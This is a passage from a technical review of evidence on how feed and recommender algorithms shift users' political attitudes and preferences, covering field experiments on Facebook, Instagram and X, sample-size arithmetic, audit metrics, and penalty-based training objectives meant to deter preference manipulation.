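*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) used this design on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. For three months, some participants saw the newest posts first while others kept the usual algorithm. There were around 40,000 volunteers, according to the news report *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023). On Facebook, the chronological feed increased political content by 15.2% and content from untrustworthy sources by 68.8%, and reduced uncivil posts by 43%, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), a summary by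 NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. People on the usual feed spent 73% more time each day than the average US user, while people on the chronological feed spent 37% more, or about a fifth less time than those on the usual feed. But the chronological feed did not significantly change polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

This result rules out a large effect on the people in the experiment over three months, but it is much weaker evidence about the algorithm's total effect. In *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, Cunningham, a former Facebook economist, puts the effect of the Meta experiments on affective polarization, or hostility between supporters of different parties, at under 0.03 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average.) Over the past 40 years, affective polarization in the United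 States has grown by 1.1 standard deviations. Cunningham roughly estimates that the aggregate effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments measure, because they change one person's feed for a short time and leave friends' feeds alone. At 20 times, the effect could be up to 0.6 standard deviations, more than half of the growth. The experiments alone can't rule this out, but Cunningham doubts that social media caused most of the growth, partly because polarization had been rising for 20 years before social media existed.

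Friends' feeds complicate the comparison. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, notes that people on the chronological feed often saw posts from friends who still had the algorithm, so the algorithm may have influenced them indirectly. People on the chronological feed also spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, which have their own recommenders.

A chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) reports an experiment that changed only one kind of content. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 US users of X who identified as Democrats or Republicans completed the study. They installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds. A language model checked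 political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that had at least four. After three days with unchanged feeds, one treatment group saw fewer flagged posts for a week and another saw more. Each treatment group had its own control group.

Seeing fewer of these posts made people 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and seeing more made them 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with about three years of the national trend. The content of the posts seems to matter more than who wrote them. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports an experiment that reduced people's exposure to politically like-minded sources by about a third for three months, with no measurable effect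 on their attitudes.

The X experiment also helps separate moods from more lasting changes. In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer flagged posts reported being about 5 points less angry on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more reported being about 5 points angrier. In the survey after the experiment, which asked about emotions over the past week, neither difference in anger was significant, but the difference in warmth towards the other party remained. Participants took that survey the day after the experiment ended, so it can't show whether the difference in warmth lasted a month.

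A user model can be tested on whether it predicts these results. The extension moved an average of 85 flagged posts a day down the feed in one treatment group and added an average of 11 a day in the other, yet the two effects were about the same size. A model in which every post has the same effect would have predicted a much larger change in the first group. However, the confidence intervals are wide, and the added posts, which came from other participants' feeds, may have differed from the ones moved down.

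### Whether switching an algorithm off undoes its effect

The Facebook and Instagram experiment and many reform proposals are based on the assumption that removing an algorithm shows what effects it had. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they paid active US users of X to keep their feed set to either algorithmic or chronological for seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About 24% had already been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

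The main outcome was an index of political views in which higher scores were more conservative. For people who started on the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on raised the index by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, 25% of those who were switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. For people who started on the algorithmic feed, switching it off raised the index by only 0.02 standard deviations. Neither switch significantly affected party loyalty or affective polarization.

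The index measures beliefs as well as preferences, because views on the investigations and on the war in Ukraine also depend on what people believe has happened. The part closest to measuring preferences alone is a ranking of policy issues by importance, which moved by 0.11 standard deviations towards conservative priorities.

If switching the algorithm off had fully reversed the effect of switching it on, the index would have fallen by about 0.12. The published estimate and its p-value imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.03 to 0.06, so a full reversal is very unlikely. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this is partly because of the accounts people follow. People whom the researchers switched to the algorithm were more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in their chronological feeds. By the end of the study, their chronological feeds contained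 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

However, no participant had the algorithm switched on and then off again, so the two results come from different people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated, and they used X more. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics, but they acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could still explain some of it. A more direct test would be to switch the algorithm on for people who had never used it, then switch it off some weeks later for a random half of them.

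If the asymmetry is real, the estimated effect depends heavily on when the baseline begins. X's algorithm appears to have almost no effect on existing users compared with a chronological feed from today onwards. Compared with a chronological feed from the start, its effect is about 0.12 after seven weeks, at least on people like those who had avoided the algorithm. The first comparison has the same flaw as judging a recommender by its effect on Bob after his conversion has become permanent. This flaw may also explain the null result on Facebook and Instagram, whose users had been exposed to the algorithm for years before the experiment.

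The baseline feed's composition also matters. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* argues that a chronological feed is a reasonable baseline only if researchers specify which posts it can include. A feed of only friends' original posts would probably behave very differently from one that includes everything from groups and pages.

A user model should be able to reproduce the asymmetry. A model that tracks people's tastes but not whom they follow would probably predict that their old views return once the old feed is restored.

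### How many people a small shift requires

Suppose a user model predicts that a new policy will shift some preference by 0.05 standard deviations, and the designer wants to test this with two groups of equal size. For a shift of $\delta$ standard deviations, each group needs

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

people. The number 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it is real. With $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to $15.68 / 0.0025$, or 6,272 people in each group and about 12,500 in all. A shift of 0.1 would need only a quarter as many.

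Real experiments need more people, because some participants ignore their assignment and others drop out. If 15% of each group used the other group's feed, the difference between the groups would shrink to 70% of its true size, or 0.035. Each group would then need 12,800 people. Gauthier and colleagues lost about 18% of their participants before the final survey. At that rate, the designer would have to recruit about 15,600 people per group.

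A survey at the start reduces the required sample again, because the analysis can then adjust for differences that existed before the experiment. If the first and later answers have a correlation of $\rho$, the designer can multiply the required sample by $1 - \rho^2$. With a correlation of 0.8, the sample falls from 15,600 to about 5,600.

Few independent researchers can afford even that. Piccardi and colleagues used pilot studies to set a target of 1,100 people, which was enough to detect the effects they expected. Gauthier and colleagues made no such calculation, and their budget determined the sample size. Only about 1,200 of their participants had started on the chronological feed. The confidence interval implies that this group gave them an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 0.12, the size they found. An estimate had to exceed about 0.085 to be statistically significant, so if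 the true shift were 0.05, any significant estimate in the right direction would have overstated it by at least 70%. The effect of switching the algorithm on may therefore be real but smaller than 0.12. Platforms can run larger experiments. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports no detectable effect from removing political ads for six weeks, with samples of 36,906 and 25,925 users.

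Testing a user model is harder than detecting a shift, because the designer wants to know whether the shift is the predicted size. With 6,272 people in each group and no adjustment for earlier answers, the 95% confidence interval extends 0.035 on either side of the estimate, so an observed shift of 0.05 would be compatible with a prediction of 0.02 or 0.08. Distinguishing a shift of 0.05 from one of 0.03 with the same reliability would require 39,200 people in each group.

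### Holdout groups that run for years

A company can keep a small random share of its users on a fixed version of the recommender while everyone else receives updates. This holdout group can reveal slow changes that short experiments miss. Joshua Tucker, who co-led the academic side of the Meta research, told Marketplace in *Virality, algorithms and echo chambers* that two years on a chronological feed might have produced different results than three months did. Since earlier exposure may have lasting effects, it is best to assign people to the holdout when they first join.

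The holdout and everyone else see different items, so a difference in their clicks doesn't show that their preferences differ. The designer can check by giving both groups the same slates for a while. Suppose sensational stories make up 60% of clicks on the new feed and 45% in the holdout, but 50% and 47% when everyone chooses from the same slates. Most of the original 15-point gap then came from what the feeds offered. The remaining 3 points are a better estimate of how much the groups' preferences differ, though habit or mood may still account for some of that difference.

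A holdout requires the company to keep an outdated system running, and people who find the old feed dull may leave, as they might with a random feed. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* also describes an indirect effect, in which ranking changes what people choose to post. A holdout misses this effect because its users see those posts too. Assigning whole countries or communities to different feeds would capture more of it, but would give the designer far fewer independent units to compare.

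### Auditing how the recommender responds

These designs all measure how people respond to a recommender, but an audit can also measure how the recommender responds to them. That response affects whether someone whose tastes have shifted can return to their earlier ones. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) builds such metrics from an intervention, an outcome and a rule that turns the outcome into a number.

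Their first metric, future-$k$ reachability, is the highest chance that user $i$ can give themselves of being recommended item $j$ after $k$ more steps, by rating what the system shows them in any way they like:

$$\max_{f_1,\ldots,f_k} \mathbb{E}\big[P\big(A_{i,t+k}=j \mid \text{do}(O_{i,t}=f_1(A_{i,t})),\ldots,\text{do}(O_{i,t+k-1}=f_k(A_{i,t+k-1}))\big)\big].$$

Here $A_{i,t}$ is what the system recommends to the user at step $t$, $O_{i,t}$ is the user's ratings, and each $f$ is a rule for choosing ratings. Past-$k$ reachability keeps the user's last $k$ recommendations fixed, changes the ratings, and measures how likely item $j$ could have become today. If someone sees only cat videos but different ratings last month would have brought more variety, Sharma and colleagues would not count the narrow feed as a loss of control. They would count it as one if the same person now wants dog videos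 and no future ratings will bring them.

Instability measures how far another user can change someone's recommendations:

$$\max_{f_1,\ldots,f_k} \mathbb{E}\big[d\big(P(A_{i,t+k} \mid \text{do}(O_{m,t}=f_1(A_{m,t})),\ldots),\; P(A_{i,t+k})\big)\big],$$

where $m$ is the other user, the dots stand for that user's later ratings, and $d$ is a distance between two sets of probabilities. It also has a past version, in which the auditor edits the other user's history.

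An auditor with full access to the system can find the best ratings by following gradients, which show how each small change in a rating would change the recommendations. An auditor without that access can estimate the gradients by submitting slightly different ratings and comparing the results. On about a million film ratings from 6,040 people, the second method gave smaller gains in reachability than the first, but the same values for instability.

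The researchers also varied how much randomness the recommender used. Some users could raise a film's chance of being recommended about a thousandfold by changing their last five ratings when there was little randomness, but only tenfold at best, and usually hardly at all, when there was more. (The paper's conclusion states the opposite of these measured results.) Less randomness also made recommendations less sensitive to other users' ratings. A standard matrix factorization system, which represents users and films as lists of numbers, gave users more control over their recommendations than a recurrent neural network did, but also made those recommendations easier for other users to influence.

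These metrics don't require a user model, because the auditor sets the ratings. For the same reason, they can't show whether anyone's preferences have shifted. A user might be able to reach every film in the catalogue even though the system has shaped their tastes. But an auditor could define a metric for induced preference shifts in the same way. The intervention would be $k$ steps of the new policy instead of the baseline, the outcome would be a choice from a fixed test slate, and the metric would be the difference between the two policies in how often people choose each type of item. Measuring it would again require real people or a user model.

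### Signs that an estimate is failing

| Sign | Probable fault |
|---|---|
| A model with fixed tastes predicts later choices equally well | The logs contain no evidence for the estimated shifts |
| Accuracy drops sharply on logs from a policy left out of training | The model has learned habits specific to the old policies |
| Estimated preferences jump on the day the site changes its layout | The choice formula mistakes the effect of the layout for a change of taste |
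| Two choice formulas predict behaviour equally well but give very different shifts | The data cannot determine the size of the shift |
| The model reports a shift between two random groups on the same feed | The estimate is picking up noise, or the groups were not really random |
| Two groups choose alike from the same slates, though the model says their tastes differ | The model has confused what the feeds offered with what people wanted |
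| Survey answers repeatedly move against the estimated shift | The model and the survey measure different things, and at least one is not measuring preferences |
| The model predicts that an old feed will restore old preferences, and it doesn't | The model leaves out something that lasts, such as the accounts people follow |
| The predicted shift lies outside the confidence interval of a sound experiment | The model has the size or direction of the effect wrong |

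## Adding a penalty to the training objective

A designer can use estimates of preference shifts to reject a bad policy after training. These estimates can also be part of the training objective, so that a system loses reward when it changes people in ways the designer hasn't approved. Carroll and colleagues tried this in their 2022 simulations. They chose "safe shifts", meaning preference changes that designers have decided to trust, and penalized a recommender for moving users away from them. One safe shift was for users to keep their initial preferences, and the other was the natural course of their preferences, approximated by a random feed.

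This approach is deliberately cautious. The designer only has to name some changes that are probably not too bad, rather than say which changes are good.

### Measuring the distance from a safe shift

The distance is the same gap in value that Carroll and colleagues used to compare baselines, here measured against the safe preferences:

$$D(u^\pi, u^{\text{safe}}) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[(x_t^\pi)^\top u_t^\pi - (x_t^\pi)^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\big].$$

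Here $x_t^\pi$ is the item the user picks at step $t$ under policy $\pi$, $u_t^\pi$ is the user's preferences at that step, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is the preferences the safe shift would have produced. For the reader whose preferences went from (2, 1) to (0, 3), a sensational story was worth 1 at first and is worth 3 now, so each one she picks adds 2 to the distance from her initial preferences.

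The distance depends on what the user picks, so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. If the reader's preferences had gone from (2, 1) to (2, 3) and she picked a dry report, the distance would be zero, since the report is worth 2 either way. The distance can also be negative. A reader at (0, 3) who picks a dry report gets nothing from it, but her earlier self would have got 2, so the distance is −2. Subtracting a negative distance adds to the reward, so a system can increase its reward by showing a changed reader things that suit her earlier preferences. Carroll and colleagues note that designers could easily substitute another measure.

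### From the distance to a training objective

Let $\hat r_t(u)$ be the value of the item picked at step $t$ under preferences $u$. The penalized objective is total engagement minus the two distances, with penalty weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$:

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\hat r_t(u_t^\pi)\big] - \nu_1 D(u^\pi, u_0) - \nu_2 D(u^\pi, u^{\text{rnd}}).$$

The preferences $u_0$ are the initial ones and $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ are those the user would have at step $t$ on the random feed. Each distance contains a copy of current engagement, so substituting the definition and collecting terms gives

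$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[(1-\nu_1-\nu_2)\,\hat r_t(u_t^\pi) + \nu_1\, \hat r_t(u_0) + \nu_2\, \hat r_t(u_t^{\text{rnd}})\big].$$

The penalty therefore turns the objective into a weighted average of three judgements of the same items. The 2024 paper calls these judgements real-time reward, initial reward and natural-shifts reward.

Carroll and colleagues write the objective with a weight of 1 on current engagement, which means dividing every term by $1-\nu_1-\nu_2$. The other two weights become $\nu_1' = \nu_1/(1-\nu_1-\nu_2)$ and $\nu_2' = \nu_2/(1-\nu_1-\nu_2)$. They set both to 1, which corresponds to $\nu_1 = \nu_2 = 1/3$.

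The division only makes sense if the penalty weights sum to less than one. If they sum to one, current engagement drops out of the objective, and if they sum to more, its weight becomes negative. With both at 0.6, for example, the weight on current engagement is −0.2. Given two feeds that are equally good by the safe preferences, the system would then favor the one the user enjoys less now.

The reader's case shows how large the weights need to be. Suppose that a random feed would have left her at (1.5, 1.5).

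| What the system does | Value now | Value under initial preferences | Value under natural preferences | Penalized value at $\nu_1 = \nu_2 = 1/3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps her at (2, 1) and shows dry reports | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.83 |
| Moves her to (0, 3) and shows sensational stories | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.83 |

Without the penalty, the system gains 1 per step by changing her preferences. Penalty weights of exactly one third cancel this gain, so any loss during the change makes it a net loss. With smaller weights, the change still produces a net gain over a long enough horizon.

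The stronger the obsession, the larger the weights needed to deter manipulation. If the system could move her to (0, 4), each weight would have to reach 0.4, and for (0, 10) it would have to reach 0.47. As the obsession grows, the required weight approaches one half, where current engagement no longer counts. So for any fixed weights that still count current engagement, a strong enough obsession would make manipulation score higher on the objective. This problem couldn't arise in the 2022 simulation, because all preferences there had the same strength.

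### Training with the penalty

Training on real people would expose them to the policies the designer wants to avoid, so the recommender trains on the user model learned from logs. The procedure repeats these steps:

1. The recommender shows a slate, and the user model draws a choice from it.
2. The backward network estimates the user's initial preferences from the simulated history.
3. The forward network estimates the user's current preferences.
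4. A third network estimates the preferences the user would have by now on the random feed.
5. The program values the chosen item under all three sets of preferences and combines the values into the reward for that step.
6. After many simulated histories, the learning algorithm adjusts the policy toward slates that earned more.

The fourth step could take the most computation, because it requires simulating an alternative history for every user at every timestep. Carroll and colleagues could instead train a network to output the natural course directly for the user base as a whole, because their random feed shows the same even mix whatever the user does. A designer couldn't do this with a trusted policy that responds to each user.

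The learning algorithm was proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update changes the policy. The recommender chose from only six slates, each centred on a different part of the circle of tastes. Each training run took less than 30 minutes on a laptop.

Anyone implementing the method should beware of an apparent misprint in the paper. The text subtracts the distance from engagement, but the printed pseudocode for the training loop, Algorithm 3, adds it:

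$$r_t^{RL} = \mathbb{E}[\hat r_t] + D_t.$$

With the plus sign, current engagement counts twice and value under the safe preferences counts negatively. The reader at (0, 3) who picks a sensational story would earn the system 3 + 2 = 5, while the unchanged reader who picks a dry report would earn it 2. The penalty would reward the system for changing her preferences. The published results fit subtraction, since the penalized recommenders stayed much closer to the safe preferences. Correcting the sign alone isn't enough, because the distance in that line has a weight of 1, so current engagement would cancel and leave only the value under the safe preferences. The designer should use the weighted formula above.

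### The gain and the cost in simulation

Carroll and colleagues first tested the recommenders under ideal conditions. They trained the recommenders directly on the simulated users rather than on a learned model of them (oracle training), and computed the scores by exact inference using the true rule of preference change (oracle evaluation). Each figure is a total over a user's history, averaged over 1,000 histories.

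| Score | Myopic, no penalty | Long-horizon, no penalty | Myopic, penalized | Long-horizon, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value under current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Value under initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Value under natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The unpenalized long-horizon recommender earned the most engagement, but the items its users chose had about zero value under their initial preferences (−0.08) and negative value under their natural preferences (−1.09). Adding the penalty raised these values to 6.21 and 4.57, respectively, but reduced engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28.

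How large that loss seems depends on which recommender the company uses now. If it uses a myopic one, switching to the penalized long-horizon system would lower engagement by about 8%, from 5.71 to 5.28. The company could instead keep the short horizon and add the penalty, which raised engagement by 9% in this simulation and improved both of the other scores. That improvement may not be dependable, because a myopic system pursues the penalized objective one step at a time, and Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting behavior as somewhat arbitrary. The standard errors, all below 0.1, reflect variation between simulated histories and not how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

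The penalized long-horizon recommender also provides an example of a negative distance from initial preferences. Its users valued what they picked at 5.28, but would have valued it at 6.21 under their initial preferences, so the distance was −0.93. Users' preferences had still shifted, and the system was choosing items that fitted their old preferences better than their new ones.

A company can't train on oracle data, so the researchers repeated the long-horizon experiment with the learned user model. Each cell in the next table gives the true score first and the user model's estimate second.

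| Training | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, no penalty | 7.49 / 5.58 | −0.08 / 1.28 | −1.09 / 2.05 | 6.33 / 8.91 |
| Oracle, penalized | 5.28 / 5.42 | 6.21 / 5.57 | 4.57 / 3.88 | 16.05 / 14.87 |
| User model, no penalty | 6.40 / 6.49 | −1.24 / −0.80 | −1.83 / 1.48 | 3.36 / 7.17 |
| User model, penalized | 5.48 / 5.78 | 5.61 / 4.94 | 4.43 / 4.41 | 15.52 / 15.15 |

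The penalized recommender trained on the user model reached a true sum of 15.52, only 3% below the recommender with oracle training. A system trained against a learned model may find and exploit the model's mistakes, but there is little sign of that here.

With the user model, the penalty reduced engagement by about 14% (from 6.40 to 5.48). This drop is smaller than under oracle training, mostly because the unpenalized recommender did worse, with engagement of 6.40 instead of 7.49. The penalized recommender did slightly better than under oracle training.

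The estimates would be less useful to a company for predicting how much engagement it would lose. For the two recommenders with oracle training, the user model estimates a 3% loss, but the true loss is 30%. For the two it helped to train, it estimates an 11% loss, close to the true 14%. A company that used the model to evaluate an existing manipulative recommender could therefore badly underestimate how much revenue depended on the manipulation.

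The user model's estimates reverse the order of the two penalized recommenders, although Carroll and colleagues say that the estimates keep the recommenders in the right order. The one with oracle training has the higher true sum but the lower estimated sum. The gap between the two recommenders is small, so the mistake matters little in itself, but it suggests that the user model is unreliable for choosing between nearly equal policies.

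### Which recommender wins at which weight

The sum in these tables gives all three scores equal weight. Someone who cares more about engagement would weigh them differently. Suppose current engagement has weight 1 and each safe-shift score has weight $w$. The four recommenders with oracle training then score as follows.

| Recommender | Score | $w=0$ | $w=0.1$ | $w=0.2$ | $w=0.5$ | $w=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
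| Myopic, no penalty | $5.71 + 4.00w$ | 5.71 | 6.11 | 6.51 | 7.71 | 9.71 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | $7.49 - 1.17w$ | 7.49 | 7.37 | 7.26 | 6.91 | 6.32 |
| Myopic, penalized | $6.20 + 6.71w$ | 6.20 | 6.87 | 7.54 | 9.56 | 12.91 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | $5.28 + 10.78w$ | 5.28 | 6.36 | 7.44 | 10.67 | 16.06 |

The unpenalized long-horizon recommender performs best when $w$ is below about 0.16, the penalized myopic one when $w$ is between about 0.16 and 0.23, and the penalized long-horizon one when $w$ is higher. The unpenalized myopic recommender never performs best. The two thresholds correspond to original weights of about 0.12 and 0.16 on each penalty.

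The case for the penalized long-horizon recommender therefore holds even with unequal weights, as long as a unit of value to the user's initial self and a unit to their natural self each count for at least a quarter as much as a unit of current engagement. The comparison may slightly understate how well penalized recommenders can do at low weights, because the researchers trained both of them at $w = 1$. One trained at $w = 0.15$ might beat all four at that weight.

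### How far to trust the result

The penalized recommenders were trained to maximize the sum, so a higher score shows that the training worked, but not that users were better off. Carroll and colleagues defend the sum as a better proxy for value than any of its three parts, and describe it as a way to hedge against uncertainty about what a preference shift is worth. That is a reasonable argument for training on the sum, but testing the result requires a measure not used in training. Carroll and colleagues tested the two penalties only together, but they could have penalized distance from initial preferences alone and checked whether users also stayed closer to their natural course.

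The comparison between the unpenalized recommenders is less circular because neither was trained on the safe-shift scores. The one that visibly drove users' tastes to a single region did worse on both scores. This supports using the scores to flag suspicious policies, but it provides little evidence about whether they work as penalties.

The environment was also favorable to the method. The researchers chose the predictable regions so that a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate, and they acknowledge that not every real setting has this property. Where manipulation increases engagement less, the penalty would prevent less harm and probably reduce engagement less, so the 30% figure can't be applied to a real platform. And because the simulated users couldn't decline a slate, the simulation can't measure the loss when a bored user leaves.

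It also helped that the two safe shifts roughly agreed. With initial preferences near 130 degrees and natural ones drifting toward 80, an item at 105 degrees suits both well. If natural preferences had drifted to the opposite side of the circle from the initial ones, each item's value under one would have been the negative of its value under the other. At equal weights the two terms would then have cancelled, leaving ordinary engagement training. Even at 120 degrees apart, the two terms together are only as strong as one alone. A designer who adds several safe shifts as a hedge should therefore check that they don't point in opposite directions. Penalizing only the distance to the nearest safe shift would avoid the cancellation, though it would allow more change.

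The most basic objection is that the penalty also applies to harmless and welcome changes. Suppose a friend introduces the reader to science writing, and the value she places on it rises from 0 to 3, while she still values dry reports at 2. The user model has no data about the friend, so it estimates that her natural preferences also put science at 0 and dry reports at 2. With equal weights, a science article scores (3 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1 and a dry report scores 2. The penalty makes her worse off, because the system keeps showing her dry reports although she now prefers science and the recommender did not cause the change.

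Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback because no list of safe shifts is likely to be complete. Kanwal and Tran would presumably find it too serious, because they regard influence on preferences as neither bad in itself nor avoidable. Whether the drawback is acceptable depends on the application. For political news, a company might accept a somewhat stale feed in return for less steering. Users of a music service often want their tastes to grow, so the same penalty would undermine much of the service's purpose.

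### Penalizing the destination instead

No published work appears to have replicated the 2022 experiment, either with other simulated users or with real logs. Later research has added other penalties to recommender training, but these generally target the preferences users end up with rather than how much the system has changed them.

Chandrasekaran, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization*, penalize extreme opinions. Each user has an opinion $x_i$ between −1 and 1, and the recommender minimizes

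$$-\sum_i \mathbb{E}[c_i] + \gamma \sum_i s(x_i),$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if user $i$ clicks and 0 otherwise. The function $s$ is zero for opinions inside a moderate band and grows with the square of the distance outside it. The number $\gamma$ sets how many clicks the designer will give up for moderation.

In one example model, a user with opinion $x$ clicks on an article with position $p$ with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 xp$. A user with opinion 0.5 clicks on the most extreme article on their own side 75% of the time, and a user with opinion 0.9 does so 95% of the time. Moving a user from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore gains 0.20 clicks per article. If the moderate band runs from −0.2 to 0.2, the move also raises the penalty from 0.09 to 0.49. It lowers the training objective once the penalty's weight $\gamma$ exceeds 0.20/0.40, or 0.5.

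The recommender also estimates how users influence one another, so it can account for how an article shown to one person may shift the opinions of friends. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that it significantly reduced polarization in simulations and kept engagement high. The recommender needs only click data once it is running, but the network that infers opinions from clicks must first learn from examples in which the opinions are known.

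This penalty and the 2022 one can differ for the same user. A user who starts with an opinion of 0.9 and keeps it incurs a penalty here but none for distance from initial preferences. If the recommender moves the user to 0.5, the penalty here falls, while a penalty on preference shifts may rise. The designer has decided that moderate opinions are better and rewards the system for producing them. That may be defensible for some issues, but it is a form of steering, and it treats a user with an unusual and well-founded view the same as a fanatic.

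Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, penalize harmful choices. Their recommender never shows harmful items, but users who reject its suggestions may find such items elsewhere. It maximizes

$$p_{\text{CLK}} - \lambda\, p_{\text{H}}, \qquad p_{\text{H}} = (1 - p_{\text{CLK}})\,h,$$

where $p_{\text{CLK}}$ is the probability that the user accepts a suggestion, $p_{\text{H}}$ is the probability of a harmful choice, and $h$ is the chance that someone who looks elsewhere picks something harmful.

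The penalty provably has no effect on the best policy if the designer treats preferences as fixed. The proof for recommendation lists of limited length is short. With fixed preferences, $h$ is a constant, so the objective equals $(1 + \lambda h)\,p_{\text{CLK}} - \lambda h$, and the policy that maximizes clicks also maximizes the objective, however large $\lambda$ is. The penalty changes the best policy only when training accounts for how today's recommendations affect $h$ later.

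The 2022 penalty also has no effect if the user model assumes fixed preferences, because the current, initial and natural preferences are then the same and both distances are zero. A company using such a model could therefore add the penalty to its code and report that it had done so without changing how its system behaves.

To test their method, Chee and colleagues estimated the tastes of 100 people in each of five film genres from real ratings and assumed that tastes move toward whatever people watch. They counted a film as harmful if it had the worst rating in any category of a parental guide, such as violence or profanity. Their recommender reduced harmful choices by 15% to 31%, depending on the genre, and raised clicks by 4% to 11%, compared with one that assumed fixed tastes.

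This is consistent with the 30% loss in the 2022 simulation. In this model, users avoid a harmful choice whenever they accept a suggestion, so clicks and safety mostly increase together. The researchers designed the earlier simulation so that manipulation would increase engagement. Chee and colleagues' recommender also favored films that resembled the average harmless one, which draws users' tastes toward such films. It therefore reduces harm partly by inducing a preference shift that its designers consider good.

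A designer who can predict how recommendations change people can use the same model to change them on purpose. *Influencing Bandits* (2024) develops algorithms for doing this, motivated by advertising, which aims to persuade people to adopt particular preferences. Whether such a model is used to protect users or to manipulate them depends on the objective the company chooses.

Some penalties in recommender training don't concern the user. *DARLR* (2025) describes a recommender that learns from logs to increase long-term engagement, with a penalty for actions whose results it can't predict reliably. Such a penalty wouldn't stop a recommender from manipulating people in ways that often succeeded in its logs. But it might be useful alongside a penalty on preference shifts, because it would keep the policy close to situations where the user model's estimates are fairly accurate.

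### Choosing the weights in practice

Experiments can show what would be lost with each choice, but not how much engagement a company ought to give up to avoid a given shift. Carroll and colleagues make that decision slightly easier by expressing all three terms in the same unit, the value of an item to a user, so a weight of one third on each term means that the three judgements count equally. The other penalties need an exchange rate between different quantities. Chee and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 100 in their main experiment, which means the designer would give up 100 clicks to avoid one harmful choice.

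A sensible first step is to train a policy at each of several weights and compare the results. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) does something similar with 100 simulated users over 30 steps, varying how often the recommender shows content that differs from their opinions. Lower polarization came with lower engagement, so the designer had to look for an acceptable compromise. For a penalty on preference shifts, it is most useful to look for a range of weights in which the shift falls quickly and engagement falls slowly. The 2022 paper reports only one nonzero weight, so it can't show whether such a range exists.

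Companies already tune weights of this kind in simulation. *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (2024) describes a system that asks people which artists they like, and must balance showing artists they will probably click on against covering a wide range of music. The company had launched the system with a trade-off weight of 0.1, and the researchers then tested nine other values on simulated users to look for a better one. The same procedure would work for penalty weights if the simulator were accurate about preferences as well as clicks. Since the 2022 user model estimated a 30% loss of engagement as only 3%, a designer should confirm the chosen weight with a small live experiment.

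Instagram's method for testing the terms in its ranking formula would suit that experiment. *Baseline and Incremental* (2026) describes how the company compares four groups of users: one with neither of two related terms, two with one term each, and one with both. The company considers a term a failure if it doesn't change the behavior it is meant to change, even if other things improve. For preference shifts, the four groups would have no penalty, the penalty on distance from initial preferences, the penalty on distance from the natural course, and both. Researchers would measure what people choose from identical test slates some months later, or what they report in surveys.

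Instagram kept each term's weight the same whether it used the term alone or with the other, which gave the combination an advantage over at least one of the single terms. A fair comparison of the two preference penalties would tune the weight separately for each group. It would also need far more people than a test of clicks, because the shifts are small and slow to appear. A company that finds the search for weights too uncertain could instead set a maximum acceptable shift and maximize engagement within that limit.

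## Constraining influence or removing the incentive for it

Under a weighted penalty, a system still gains by shifting people's preferences whenever the extra engagement outweighs the penalty. A constraint caps the shift, however much engagement a larger one would bring. A path-specific objective instead calculates the reward as if the system had no effect on people's preferences, so shifting them doesn't increase the reward.

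### From exact equality to a budget

The strictest constraint is part of constrained real-time reward, one of the eight objectives in the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues. It requires every possible way a person's preferences could develop to be exactly as likely as under inaction. Suppose that watching a cooking video makes someone slightly more likely to enjoy the next one. Any feed with more or fewer cooking videos than the inaction baseline then breaks the constraint, which rules out personalization. The constraint allows only changes that don't affect preferences, such as loading the videos faster. Nobody could verify exact equality on real people, because two random groups on the same feed will differ a little by chance.

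Kanwal and Tran allow some tolerance in a constraint they call bounded influence. They measure the distance at step $t$ between the preferences a person can be expected to have under the new policy $\pi$ and under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

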